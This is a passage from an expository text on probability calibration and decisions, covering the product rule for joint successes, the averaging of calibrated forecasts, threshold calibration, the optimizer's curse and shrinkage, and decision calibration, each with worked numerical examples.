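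The expected number of successes is $\sum p_i$ in all three cases, so marginal predictions are enough for someone who benefits from every success. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, model a viewer who wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Films of the genre she wants vary in value, and the others are worth nothing to her. If she will watch all ten recommended films, the best list is ten romances. If she will watch only the best of the ten, it is seven romances and three action films, because an eighth romance would add less than the third action film does.

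### Two types of viewer and four films

In an example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two of four films to a new user and succeeds if she enjoys at least one. Each film and each user is described by a vector of two numbers. The dot product of a film's vector and a user's vector is a score $x$, and the chance that the user enjoys the film is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Half of users are type A and half are type B.

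| | Film 1 (10, −10) | Film 2 (−10, 10) | Film 3 (1, 0) | Film 4 (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Type B (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The bottom row averages the two rows above it, and its probabilities are calibrated, since 62% of new users do enjoy film 3. The six possible pairs compare as follows:

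| Films | Expected number enjoyed | Product rule, at least one | Actual chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1.23 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | nearly 1 |

A type A user enjoys neither film 3 nor film 4 with probability $0.27\times0.50\approx0.13$, and the same holds for type B with the films swapped. Each type is nearly certain to enjoy one of films 1 and 2, so this pair is the best of the six, although the product rule ranks it last. For a service that instead wants users to enjoy as many films as possible, films 3 and 4 are the best choice.

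A service that follows the product rule would have trouble discovering its mistake. It recommends films 3 and 4, expects to please 85% of users and pleases 87%, so the derived utility of that pair is nearly calibrated. The large error, 0.75 instead of almost 1, is for a pair it never recommends, so its records don't show that this pair would have pleased almost all users.

### Independent outcomes that become dependent

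The verdicts of a user of known type are independent. As with the parts from one batch, only shared uncertainty makes them dependent, here uncertainty about the type. Let $\theta$ be the type and $p_i(\theta)$ the chance that a user of that type enjoys film $i$. The chance that she enjoys both films 1 and 2 is the average of $p_1(\theta)p_2(\theta)$ over the types, which gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_1(\theta),p_2(\theta)\big).$$

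The covariance for films 1 and 2 is −0.25. The chance of at least one success is $p_1+p_2$ minus the chance of both, so a negative covariance raises it above the value the product rule gives, here from 0.75 to 1. Uncertainty about a viewer's taste can produce dependence of either sign, whereas uncertainty about the machine could only produce positive dependence among the parts, because it moved all their chances in the same direction. Films 1 and 3 appeal to the same type of viewer, so the product rule overstates the value of that pair.

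Wen and colleagues' two coin forecasters both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss. The first is sure of the coin's bias, while the second believes that the coin always lands on the same side. After one tails, the first still gives tails a probability of 1/3, but the second is certain that the next toss will also be tails. Suppose a prize depends on getting at least one tails in ten tosses. The first forecaster gives this a 98% chance, while the second gives it 33%, the same as for a single toss.

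*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that sample many answers to a problem while a program checks each one. Attempts at a given problem are independent and succeed with probability $p$, but $p$ varies between problems. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts at a random problem is therefore $1-\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^k]$. For the same reason as with the parts from one batch, this is at most the product rule's figure, $1-(1-\mathbb{E}[p])^k$.

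Suppose a model solves half of the problems with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.02. Its average is 0.26, and for ten attempts at a problem the product rule gives a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The true chance is 59%, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. One failure lowers the next attempt's chance of success from 0.26 to 0.18.

On many real tasks, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail shrinks roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$, commonly with $\alpha$ below 1, rather than exponentially, as the product rule implies. Meir and colleagues prove that, with many problems and a limited number of attempts, the way to solve the most is to try each problem once and then retry the unsolved ones in turn. Staying with one problem until it is solved wastes attempts on the hardest problems.

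Two candidates can also share a requirement. Suppose two drugs act on the same biological target, which has a 50% chance of being relevant to the disease, and each drug works with probability 0.6 if it is. Each has a 0.30 chance of success, and the product rule gives 0.51 for at least one. Tammet and colleagues' formula for two routes that share a requirement of probability $s$ is $c_1+c_2-c_1c_2/s$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the routes' own chances. For these drugs, it gives $0.30+0.30-0.09/0.5=0.42$. A drug with only a 0.20 chance of success but an unrelated target would be a better second choice, since it would raise the chance of at least one success to 0.44.

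### How far the product rule can be off

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009) show in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* that, for given marginal probabilities, the true chance of at least one success is at most $e/(e-1)\approx1.58$ times the product rule's estimate. Their example shows that no smaller factor works for every $n$. If exactly one of $n$ candidates succeeds and each is equally likely to be that one, the true chance is 1, but the product rule gives $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which falls towards 0.63 as $n$ grows. Films 1 and 2 are the case $n=2$.

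The product rule can overestimate the chance of at least one success by any factor, whereas its underestimates are limited. If 100 candidates each have a 1% chance and always succeed or fail together, the true chance of at least one success is 1%, but the product rule gives 63%.

Evidence that every pair of candidates is independent only partly narrows the range. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (Ramachandra, 2026) cites a proof that pairwise independence lowers the highest possible chance of at least one success by at most a quarter. So for the 100 candidates, the true chance could be 75% or higher even if every pair were independent.

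### What an imperfect joint prediction can cost

A correct joint prediction removes these errors. For an imperfect one, Wen and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let $\bar P$ be the ideal joint prediction, which follows from the available data by exact probability calculation, and let $\hat P$ be the prediction in use. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

$$\sum_y \bar P(y)\,\log\frac{\bar P(y)}{\hat P(y)},$$

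where $y$ runs over all combinations of outcomes and the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two predictions agree. Let $d$ be its average over the data sets and cases that might arise. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a person who takes the action with the highest expected reward under $\hat P$ loses on average at most

$$\sqrt{2d}$$

compared with someone who acts on $\bar P$.

Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing $\bar P$ by $\hat P$ changes the expected reward of any action by at most half of $\sum_y|\bar P(y)-\hat P(y)|$. This can make the chosen action look better than it is and the best action look worse, each by at most that amount, so the loss is at most the whole sum. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds the sum by the square root of twice the divergence, and Jensen's inequality allows us to average. Wen and colleagues' proof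 leaves out the halving and ends with the reward that $\hat P$ predicts for the chosen action, where the bound requires the reward obtained. Including the halving closes this gap without changing the constant.

To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, $d$ must be at most 0.005. In the film example, multiplying the exact marginals gives a joint prediction for the four films with a divergence of about 0.75, even though each marginal prediction alone has a divergence of zero. The limit on the loss is then 1.22, which is more than any possible reward and so guarantees nothing. The actual loss is 0.13.

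The accuracy needed for each outcome rises with the number of outcomes. By the chain rule for divergence, $d$ is the sum of the divergences of each outcome's prediction given the outcomes before it. If each of $n$ outcomes contributes $\varepsilon$, the limit is $\sqrt{2n\varepsilon}$. To keep the limit at 0.1, each outcome can contribute at most 0.0025 when there are two outcomes, but only 0.00005 when there are 100. The reward from a set depends only on its own members, so someone choosing $k$ items from a large inventory can take $n$ to be $k$, as long as the joint prediction is this accurate for every possible set of $k$ items.

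Outside constructed examples, nobody knows $\bar P$, so nobody can measure $d$. But the average logarithmic loss of the joint predictions on test data differs from $d$ only by a constant, so it ranks forecasters in the same order. The choice of test cases matters. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes a bag of many coins, each with its own unknown bias, and a forecaster who treats every toss as an independent 50% chance. In a short test with randomly drawn coins, hardly any coin appears twice, so she scores almost as well as an ideal forecaster even though she would never learn which coins favour heads.

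Wen and colleagues extend the limit to a person who chooses repeatedly among $K$ options and learns from the results. In their example, all but one of the options pay out half the time, and the last pays either always or never, with equal probability. All the marginal predictions are 1/2, so they give no reason to try the last option first, although a single trial would settle whether it is the best. For $T$ rounds, the average loss per round under a particular strategy is at most

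$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}}+\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where the forecaster jointly predicts $\tau$ future results of every option with a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$. The first term vanishes over time. Keeping the second below 0.1 takes $\tau=5{,}000$ for ten options and 20,000 for twenty. These figures are what the proof needs, and a forecaster may do well with far less.

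### Searching for the best set

Even with an exact joint prediction, finding the best set can be hard, since 100 candidates contain about 17 trillion sets of ten. Hunter and colleagues therefore build their portfolios greedily, adding at each step the company that most raises the chance of a winner. Each addition helps less as the set grows. For such utilities, a classical theorem guarantees that a greedy choice of $k$ members achieves at least $1-(1-1/k)^k$ of the best possible value, which is 75% for pairs and about 63% for large sets. In the film example, a greedy search starts with film 3 or 4, the best single films, and can't exceed 0.87 with any partner, even though it uses the exact joint prediction.

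Yang and colleagues' method picks three of every five experiments by their individual chances of success, and the other two to do well in random scenarios that the first three do not cover. In simulations based on superconductor data, it found its first success sooner than simply choosing the top five in 70 of 360 paired runs, and later in 39. On a second set of materials, it was sooner in 49 runs and later in 39, a difference that could easily be chance.

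The scenarios draw each candidate's properties independently, so averaging over many of them comes close to applying the product rule to a different set of scores. Better modelling of dependence therefore probably doesn't explain the gain. The method also limits risk, and it reduced the share of failed experiments on the superconductors by 5.9 percentage points.

In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) tested joint predictions more directly. On synthetic data, several neural networks had similar marginal losses but clearly different joint losses. In a search for molecules that block EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers, the network with the best joint predictions matched a greedy baseline's result in up to five times fewer rounds. In a search of the company's own library, it needed up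 to ten times fewer rounds. The ten-fold figure is the stronger evidence because it comes from real measurements, whereas most of the 46,000 molecules in the EGFR test were decoys whose potency came from a statistical model. Joint predictions also required more computation, because the number of samples needed to estimate the best value in a batch grew with the square of the batch size.

Changing the definition of success can make the search easier. *Batched Bayesian optimization by maximizing the probability of including the optimum* (2024) proposes choosing the batch most likely to contain the best molecule in the whole library. Only one molecule can be the best, so the chance that a batch contains it is the sum of its members' chances, and choosing the $k$ molecules with the highest chances is optimal again. But a molecule's chance of being the best depends on how its value varies with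 the values of all the others, so calculating it still takes a joint prediction.

Dependence also matters when the members of a set vote on one answer. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose language models to answer true-or-false questions together. They prove that the $k$ most accurate models form the best group if their errors are independent. On one medical question, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% gave the right answer, while a group averaging 81% failed because most of its members made the same mistake. They show that if all the models' errors are equally correlated, adding models can't reduce the group's error rate below a fixed floor. For models that are each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variables that determine their errors, the floor is about 12%.

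## Averaging forecasts, acting on thresholds and picking the highest estimate

Multiplying calibrated inputs can give wrong values. So can averaging them, applying a cutoff or picking the highest estimate, each for a different reason.

### Averaging

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two forecasters of the same event, here called Dora and Emil. Each always announces either 25% or 75%, and the four combinations are equally common.

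| Dora | Emil | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Dora is calibrated. The event never happens in half of the cases where she says 25%, and it happens 50% of the time in the other half, so it happens 25% of the time overall. The same calculation shows that her 75% forecasts and Emil's forecasts are calibrated too. But their average is not calibrated, because the event never happens when the average is 25% and always happens when it is 75%.

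Suppose a ticket costs 20 and pays 100 if the event happens. When the average of the forecasts is 25%, a buyer who trusts it expects to gain 5 but loses 20 every time, because the event never happens in those cases.

The average goes wrong because Dora and Emil have different evidence. If both think the event unlikely, their combined evidence makes it less likely than either piece does alone, but an average cannot be lower than the lowest forecast.

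Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that the problem is general: a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. A short calculation shows why. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the forecasts, $y$ the outcome (1 or 0), and $\bar p=wp_1+(1-w)p_2$ the average, with $w$ between 0 and 1. Among the cases in which a calibrated forecaster says $v$, the average of $y\times v$ is $v^2$, so $\mathbb{E}[y\,p_1]=\mathbb{E}[p_1^2]$, and likewise for $p_2$. If $\bar p$ were calibrated, $\mathbb{E}[y\,\bar p]$ would equal $\mathbb{E}[\bar p^2]$. Expanding the square gives instead

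$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\bar p]-\mathbb{E}[\bar p^2]=w(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big],$$

which is positive unless the forecasters always agree. The positive sign also gives the direction of the error. The average is too timid, in the sense that the event's frequency rises faster than the average forecast does. In the example the frequency goes from 0% to 100% while the average goes only from 25% to 75%.

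Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, where each forecaster gives a probability distribution. Averaging calibrated distributions produces one that is too wide. They think this helps explain why averaging works so well in practice, because real forecasters' distributions are often too narrow. Errors in the inputs can even cancel completely. If an event happens half the time regardless of the forecasts, and on each occasion one forecaster says 30% and the other 70%, both are badly miscalibrated but their average is calibrated.

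Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a calibration condition that applies to any rule for combining forecasts, including averaging. Suppose the combined number $s$ contains all the information the separate forecasts give about the event, so that the event's chance given all of them is a function $\varphi(s)$. Then the combination is calibrated if and only if $\varphi(s)=s$. Dora and Emil's average contains all the information in their forecasts, but it is not calibrated, because $\varphi(0.25)=0$ and $\varphi(0.75)=1$. By Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem, a plain average of calibrated forecasts can meet the condition only if the forecasts never differ.

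One repair is to recalibrate the average by replacing each value with how often the event happened when the average took that value. For Dora and Emil, this turns 25% into 0% and 75% into 100%. Ranjan and Gneiting recalibrate by passing the average through a flexible curve fitted to past outcomes. But recalibration can't distinguish between cases with the same average. Forecasts of 40% and 60% average 50%, as do two forecasts of 50%, and the event may be more common in one case than in the other.

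Stacking avoids this loss by fitting a model that takes all the separate forecasts as inputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tried both stacking and recalibration on German loan records, combining a logistic regression with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). The calibration error, measured as the average squared gap between forecast and estimated frequency, was 0.006 for the stacked forecast and 0.013 for the plain average, but their Brier scores were equal. Recalibrating the average made it worse, raising its logarithmic loss from 0.52 to 0.75, probably because the recalibration curve was fitted to too few cases. So the theorem is no reason to prefer a recalibrated average when there are few past outcomes to fit the curve to.

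### Acting when a quantity passes a cutoff

Acting when the probability of an event exceeds a cutoff is safe if the probability is calibrated, as the umbrella example showed. It is less safe when the forecast is for a quantity, such as the length of a patient's hospital stay, because the usual definition of calibration for such forecasts is weaker.

A forecast of a quantity $Y$ is a function $F$, where $F(y)$ is the predicted probability that $Y$ is at most $y$. The forecast is average-calibrated if the outcome falls below the predicted 10% point 10% of the time, below the predicted median half the time, and so on:

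$$\Pr[F(Y)\le c]=c\quad\text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines the reliability gap of a decision rule as the difference between the average loss the forecaster predicts for the rule and the average loss that occurs. This gap matters to someone who must estimate a rule's loss before using it. For average-calibrated forecasts, it can be large even if the rule only compares a quantity with a cutoff.

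Suppose every patient in a ward stays between 2 and 4 days, with all lengths in that range equally likely. A forecaster splits the patients into two equal groups and wrongly expects their stays to differ. She predicts a stay between 0 and 4 days for group A and between 2 and 6 days for group B, again with all lengths equally likely. The actual stays always fall in the upper half of the predicted range for group A and in the lower half for group B. Across both groups, the outcomes are spread evenly over the predicted ranges, so the forecasts are average-calibrated.

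The hospital wants to book a new patient into a bed if the current patient will leave within 3 days. A wrong decision, whether a double booking or an empty bed, has a loss of 10. The forecaster gives patients in A a 75% chance of leaving in time and patients in B a 25% chance, so the hospital books the beds in A and not those in B. It expects to be wrong a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 per bed. In fact half of the patients in each group leave within 3 days, so the average loss is 5 and the reliability gap is 2.5.

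Average calibration is a weak check because errors in one group can hide errors in another, and it is easy to achieve. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) gives the standard method, which adjusts every forecast with the same function so that the outcomes spread evenly. This works for any forecast by construction. It leaves the hospital's forecasts unchanged because they are already calibrated on average. Resin and colleagues warn more generally about techniques that make forecasts appear calibrated by one definition when they may be far from meeting the strongest one.

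Sahoo and colleagues' remedy is threshold calibration. It requires the forecast to be average-calibrated within each group of cases that a cutoff rule could pick out:

$$\Pr[F(Y)\le c\mid F(y_0)\le\alpha]=c\quad\text{for every cutoff } y_0 \text{ and all } \alpha, c.$$

The hospital's forecasts do not meet this condition. Setting $y_0=3$ days and $\alpha=0.5$ selects group B, and all of group B's outcomes lie below the predicted median, when only half should.

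The condition closes the gap because it makes the predicted chance of passing any cutoff $y_0$ an ordinary calibrated yes-no forecast, so losses computed from that chance are right on average. The forecasts are average-calibrated in the group with $F(y_0)\le\alpha$ and in the slightly smaller group with a slightly lower $\alpha$. They are therefore also average-calibrated among the cases in between, where $F(y_0)$ is almost exactly $\alpha$. For these cases, $F(Y)\le\alpha$ means the same as $Y\le y_0$, so average calibration at $c=\alpha$ means that the outcome falls at or below the cutoff with probability $\alpha$, as predicted.

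The converse claim by Sahoo and colleagues, that a zero gap for all such rules implies threshold calibration, is slightly too strong. For a rule that uses the same cutoff as the losses, a zero gap requires only that $F(y_0)$ be a calibrated yes-no forecast for each $y_0$. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) also calls this weaker condition threshold calibration. A forecaster might assign two groups of patients the same probabilities of long stays, which are too high for one group and too low for the other. A rule that depends on those probabilities treats the groups alike, so the errors cancel.

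Sahoo and colleagues' algorithm achieves threshold calibration by finding the cutoff and probability level at which the forecasts are worst, splitting the cases there, recalibrating each part separately, and repeating. In the hospital example one split is enough. Both groups get the correct forecast of 2 to 4 days, and the hospital now expects to lose 5 per bed, which is its actual loss. The forecasts still contain no information about who will leave early, so recalibration doesn't reduce the loss, but the hospital can take it into account when deciding whether to book at all.

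Tests of threshold recalibration used records of 26,089 intensive-care stays and simulated decision makers with different cutoffs and costs. The average reliability gap was 0.103 without recalibration, 0.027 after average recalibration and 0.017 after threshold recalibration. In another benchmark, average recalibration barely changed the gap (0.086 before and 0.091 after), while threshold recalibration roughly halved it to 0.042. Losses changed little in most tests.

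Sahoo and colleagues also tried enforcing a stronger condition, calibration among cases with the same predicted distribution. In theory this condition guarantees a zero gap, but on a protein dataset enforcing it raised the gap from 0.052 to 0.130. Hardly any two cases have the same predicted distribution, so there was too little data to recalibrate each distribution.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages $3/(2\sqrt\pi)\approx0.85$. Someone who trusts an estimate of 0.85 and pays 0.5 for the option expects to gain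 0.35 but loses 0.5. With 30 such options, the highest estimate is about 2 too high on average.

The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the others, because its lead then depends less on luck. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaced the original figures for this case, which came from a faulty simulation and were much too low:

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Figure first published | Chance of picking the best option |
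|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

Even when the options lie a full standard deviation apart, the winner disappoints by about half a standard deviation.

A similar effect in auctions, the winner's curse, was known earlier. The highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most. *Decision System Engineering (2026)* cites classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, in which the winning bid averaged \$10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. This fits the theory, since the highest error tends to be larger when there are more bidders. However, bidders also act strategically, unlike the estimators in Smith and Winkler's example.

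The optimizer's curse does not shrink when averaged over many decisions. Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* considers an analyst who chooses between two options in each of many situations and wants to know what the whole policy is worth. If the options in each situation are equally good and the errors are as above, she overestimates the value of her choice by 0.56 on average. This bias is the same in every situation, so her estimate of the policy's value per decision is also too high by 0.56 on average, however many situations there are.

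### Unbiased estimates and calibrated ones

The curse can occur even when the estimates are right on average, which can mean two things. Let $\mu$ be an option's true value and $V$ its estimate. The estimate is unbiased given the truth if $\mathbb{E}[V\mid\mu]=\mu$, so the estimates of options truly worth 5 average 5. It is calibrated, in the same sense as a derived utility, if $\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid V]=V$, so the true values of options estimated at 5 average 5. A person choosing between options knows the estimates but not the true values, so she needs the estimates to be calibrated.

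Suppose the true values of a company's possible projects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error with the same distribution. The estimates are unbiased given the true values, but a project with an estimate of 2 is worth only 1 on average, because half of the variance among the estimates is error. If the company picks the project with the highest of three estimates, that estimate averages 1.20 and the project's true value averages 0.60.

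Halving every estimate makes it calibrated, and the curse disappears. This holds whenever the options are independent of one another. Let $g_1,\dots,g_n$ be calibrated estimates. If the options are independent, the other estimates say nothing about the value of option $i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i\mid g_1,\dots,g_n]=\mathbb{E}[\mu_i\mid g_i]=g_i.$$

The estimates determine which option the person picks. So given all the estimates, the picked option is worth its own estimate on average, and the person has no reason to expect disappointment.

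If the options are dependent, the first equality can fail. Suppose Dora and Emil each sell a share in the same venture, which pays 1 if it succeeds, and their forecasts are those in the table above. An investor buys from whichever gives the higher chance of success. The higher forecast is 75% in three cases out of four and 25% in the rest, so she expects 0.625 on average. The venture succeeds half the time, so she gets 0.5 on average, although both forecasters are calibrated.

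She needs an estimate that is calibrated given *all* the estimates, which is 0%, 50% or 100% depending on both forecasts. Her expected and actual returns then both average 0.5.

Funding every project whose estimate is above a fixed threshold is an easier problem than picking the best project, because whether a project passes depends only on its own estimate. If each estimate is calibrated, the funded projects return as much as estimated on average, however dependent the projects are on each other. Other projects' estimates matter only when projects are ranked against each other, because the choice of one then depends on the estimates of the rest.

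### Shrinkage and the prior

Smith and Winkler's repair is to start with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates, and to update it by Bayes' rule. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimate's error is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the updated estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid V]=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

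The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls, or shrinks, each estimate towards the prior mean, and noisier estimates more strongly. In the company's case the fraction is 1/2.

When the errors are the same size and the options share a prior, shrinkage lowers the estimates but doesn't change their order. When the errors are unequal, shrinkage can also change the choice. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, a risky option's estimate of 10 with an error of 6 shrinks to 2, while a well-studied option's estimate of 6 with an error of 3 shrinks to 3. The well-studied option is then the better choice.

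All of this depends on having the right prior. Suppose the company assumes a wrong standard deviation for its projects' true values, which is really 1:

| Assumed standard deviation | Fraction kept | Expected value of the best of three | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| no shrinkage | 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

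A prior that is too wide corrects only part of the curse, and one that is too narrow makes the company turn down projects worth having. The company chooses the same one of the three projects in every row, but when the errors are unequal, the prior can also change the choice. If the prior's standard deviation in the previous example is 6 instead of 3, the estimates shrink to 5 for the risky option and 4.8 for the other, so the risky option now has the higher estimate.

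Shrinking each estimate separately also fails when the options' values are related. Suppose three options all have the same unknown value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are again of size 1. Halving each estimate makes it calibrated on its own, but the highest of the three still averages 0.42, while the options are worth 0 on average. The analyst has to apply Bayes' rule to all the estimates together, which here gives the three options the same value. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends Smith and Winkler's method, makes this point about prior information that the options share. Another objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use.

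Organisations that make many similar decisions can estimate the prior from their records. Meta, for instance, runs many randomised experiments on its products and launches the changes that look best. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates are arguably most sensitive to the prior when someone has selected which results to look at. Their method therefore adjusts the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment. In the 2026 version, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues report less bias and more accurate uncertainty ranges than existing methods, in simulations and on Meta's own experiments, even when the modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

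The best correction also depends on its purpose, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). The paper distinguishes the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, which is the loss from not having picked the truly best option. For example, the company in the table could have a prior so wrong that it ruins the budget forecasts, without making the choice among the three projects any worse.

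## Theorems on which forms of calibration are enough

A forecaster usually doesn't know what people will calculate from her probabilities. When several outcomes are possible, the strongest protection she can offer all of them is distribution calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities to be right together. Let $\hat p(X)$ be the list that a predictor returns on the information $X$, and write the outcome $Y$ as a list too, with 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. Distribution calibration means that

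$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \hat p(X)=q]=q\quad\text{for every list } q \text{ that the predictor returns.}$$

Anyone whose utility depends on her action and the outcome can then treat the listed probabilities as correct when computing her expected utility, for the same reason as with a single yes-or-no event. This also covers products if the list gives a probability for each combination of events. A calibrated list for a batch of 20 parts would include the right chance that all of them work, but it would need $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ entries.

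The condition is hard to check because it requires enough cases for each list of probabilities separately. If a predictor for seven diagnoses rounds its probabilities to tenths, it can return 8,008 different lists, and with 20 diagnoses it can return about 20 million. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that the amount of data needed tends to grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. A predictor that returns the same list every time is easy to check, but it is as uninformative as Ada's constant 30%.

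### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues' alternative starts from the people who use the forecasts. Let $\ell(y,a)$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $\delta$ be a decision rule, which turns each list into an action. Draw a simulated outcome $\hat Y$ from the predicted list $\hat p(X)$. A predictor is decision calibrated for a set of losses and a set of rules if, for each loss and rule in them that share the same actions,

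$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big].$$

The left side is the average loss a user can compute in advance, and the right side is the loss she suffers. In the terms of the hospital-bed example, the reliability gap is zero. Because the equation holds for the option the rule picks, a user whose rule it covers does not suffer the optimizer's curse on average.

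Suppose a predictor sorts patients into four equally large groups by their chance of cancer. Fiona and Gustav each run a clinic and assign a loss of 10 to a missed cancer. Fiona assigns a loss of 2 to a biopsy, whatever it finds, so she orders one when the chance of cancer exceeds 20%. Gustav assigns a biopsy a loss of 3.5, so his cutoff is 35%.

| Forecast | Actual frequency | Fiona's choice | Expected loss | Actual loss | Gustav's choice | Expected loss | Actual loss |
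|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0.5 | 1 |
| 15% | 10% | none | 1.5 | 1 | none | 1.5 | 1 |
| 30% | 40% | biopsy | 2 | 2 | none | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 40% | biopsy | 2 | 2 | biopsy | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | 1.5 | | 2.125 | 2.375 |

None of the four forecasts is calibrated, but the predictor is decision calibrated for Fiona. It is right on average among the patients she sends for a biopsy (40%) and among the others (10%), which is all she needs to budget correctly. It is not decision calibrated for Gustav, because his cutoff separates two groups whose errors cancel only when the groups are combined.

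Several older definitions of calibration are equivalent to decision calibration for particular users. The popular check on the top prediction, for instance, is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name an outcome, losing 1 if they are wrong, or decline to answer and lose a fixed amount. Distribution calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for every possible loss, including the losses of people who have a separate action for each list of predicted probabilities.

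### Why a limit on the number of actions helps

Real users seldom have that many actions, so Zhao and colleagues consider all losses with at most $K$ of them. A rule with $K$ actions divides the possible lists into regions $R_1,\dots,R_K$, one for each action. Inside a region the action is fixed and the expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so only the predictor's average error there affects the gap between predicted and actual loss. If the losses for each action, taken as a list, have length at most 1, the largest possible gap for a given rule is

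$$\sum_{a=1}^{K}\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(X)-Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat p(X)\in R_a\}\big]\Big\|,$$

where the bars denote the length of a list of numbers and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A predictor is decision calibrated with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if this sum is at most $\varepsilon$ for every division that could come from minimising expected loss. Such divisions have straight boundaries, since two actions are equally good where two linear functions are equal. With $C$ possible outcomes, $K\times C$ numbers describe any such division, and a sample whose size grows polynomially in $K$, $C$ and $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to estimate the sum for all of them at once.

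The saving depends on the tolerance. With $\varepsilon=0$, decision calibration for two actions is as demanding as distribution calibration. A choice between two actions can divide the space of lists along any straight cut. If the average error is zero on each side of every cut, it is also zero in every slice between two parallel cuts. A theorem of Cramér and Wold then implies that it is zero for each list.

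With a positive tolerance, errors on individual lists can cancel. Suppose a predictor returns 10,000 different lists equally often, and the true frequencies for each list differ from it by an error of length 0.1 in a random direction. For a division into $K$ equal regions fixed beforehand, the sum is about $0.1\sqrt{K/10{,}000}$. That is 0.0014 for a user with two actions and 0.01 for one with 100, and it reaches 0.1 only for one with 10,000. The worst division gives a larger sum than a typical one, but for a user with two actions the sum is still far below 0.1.

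### Recalibrating for many users

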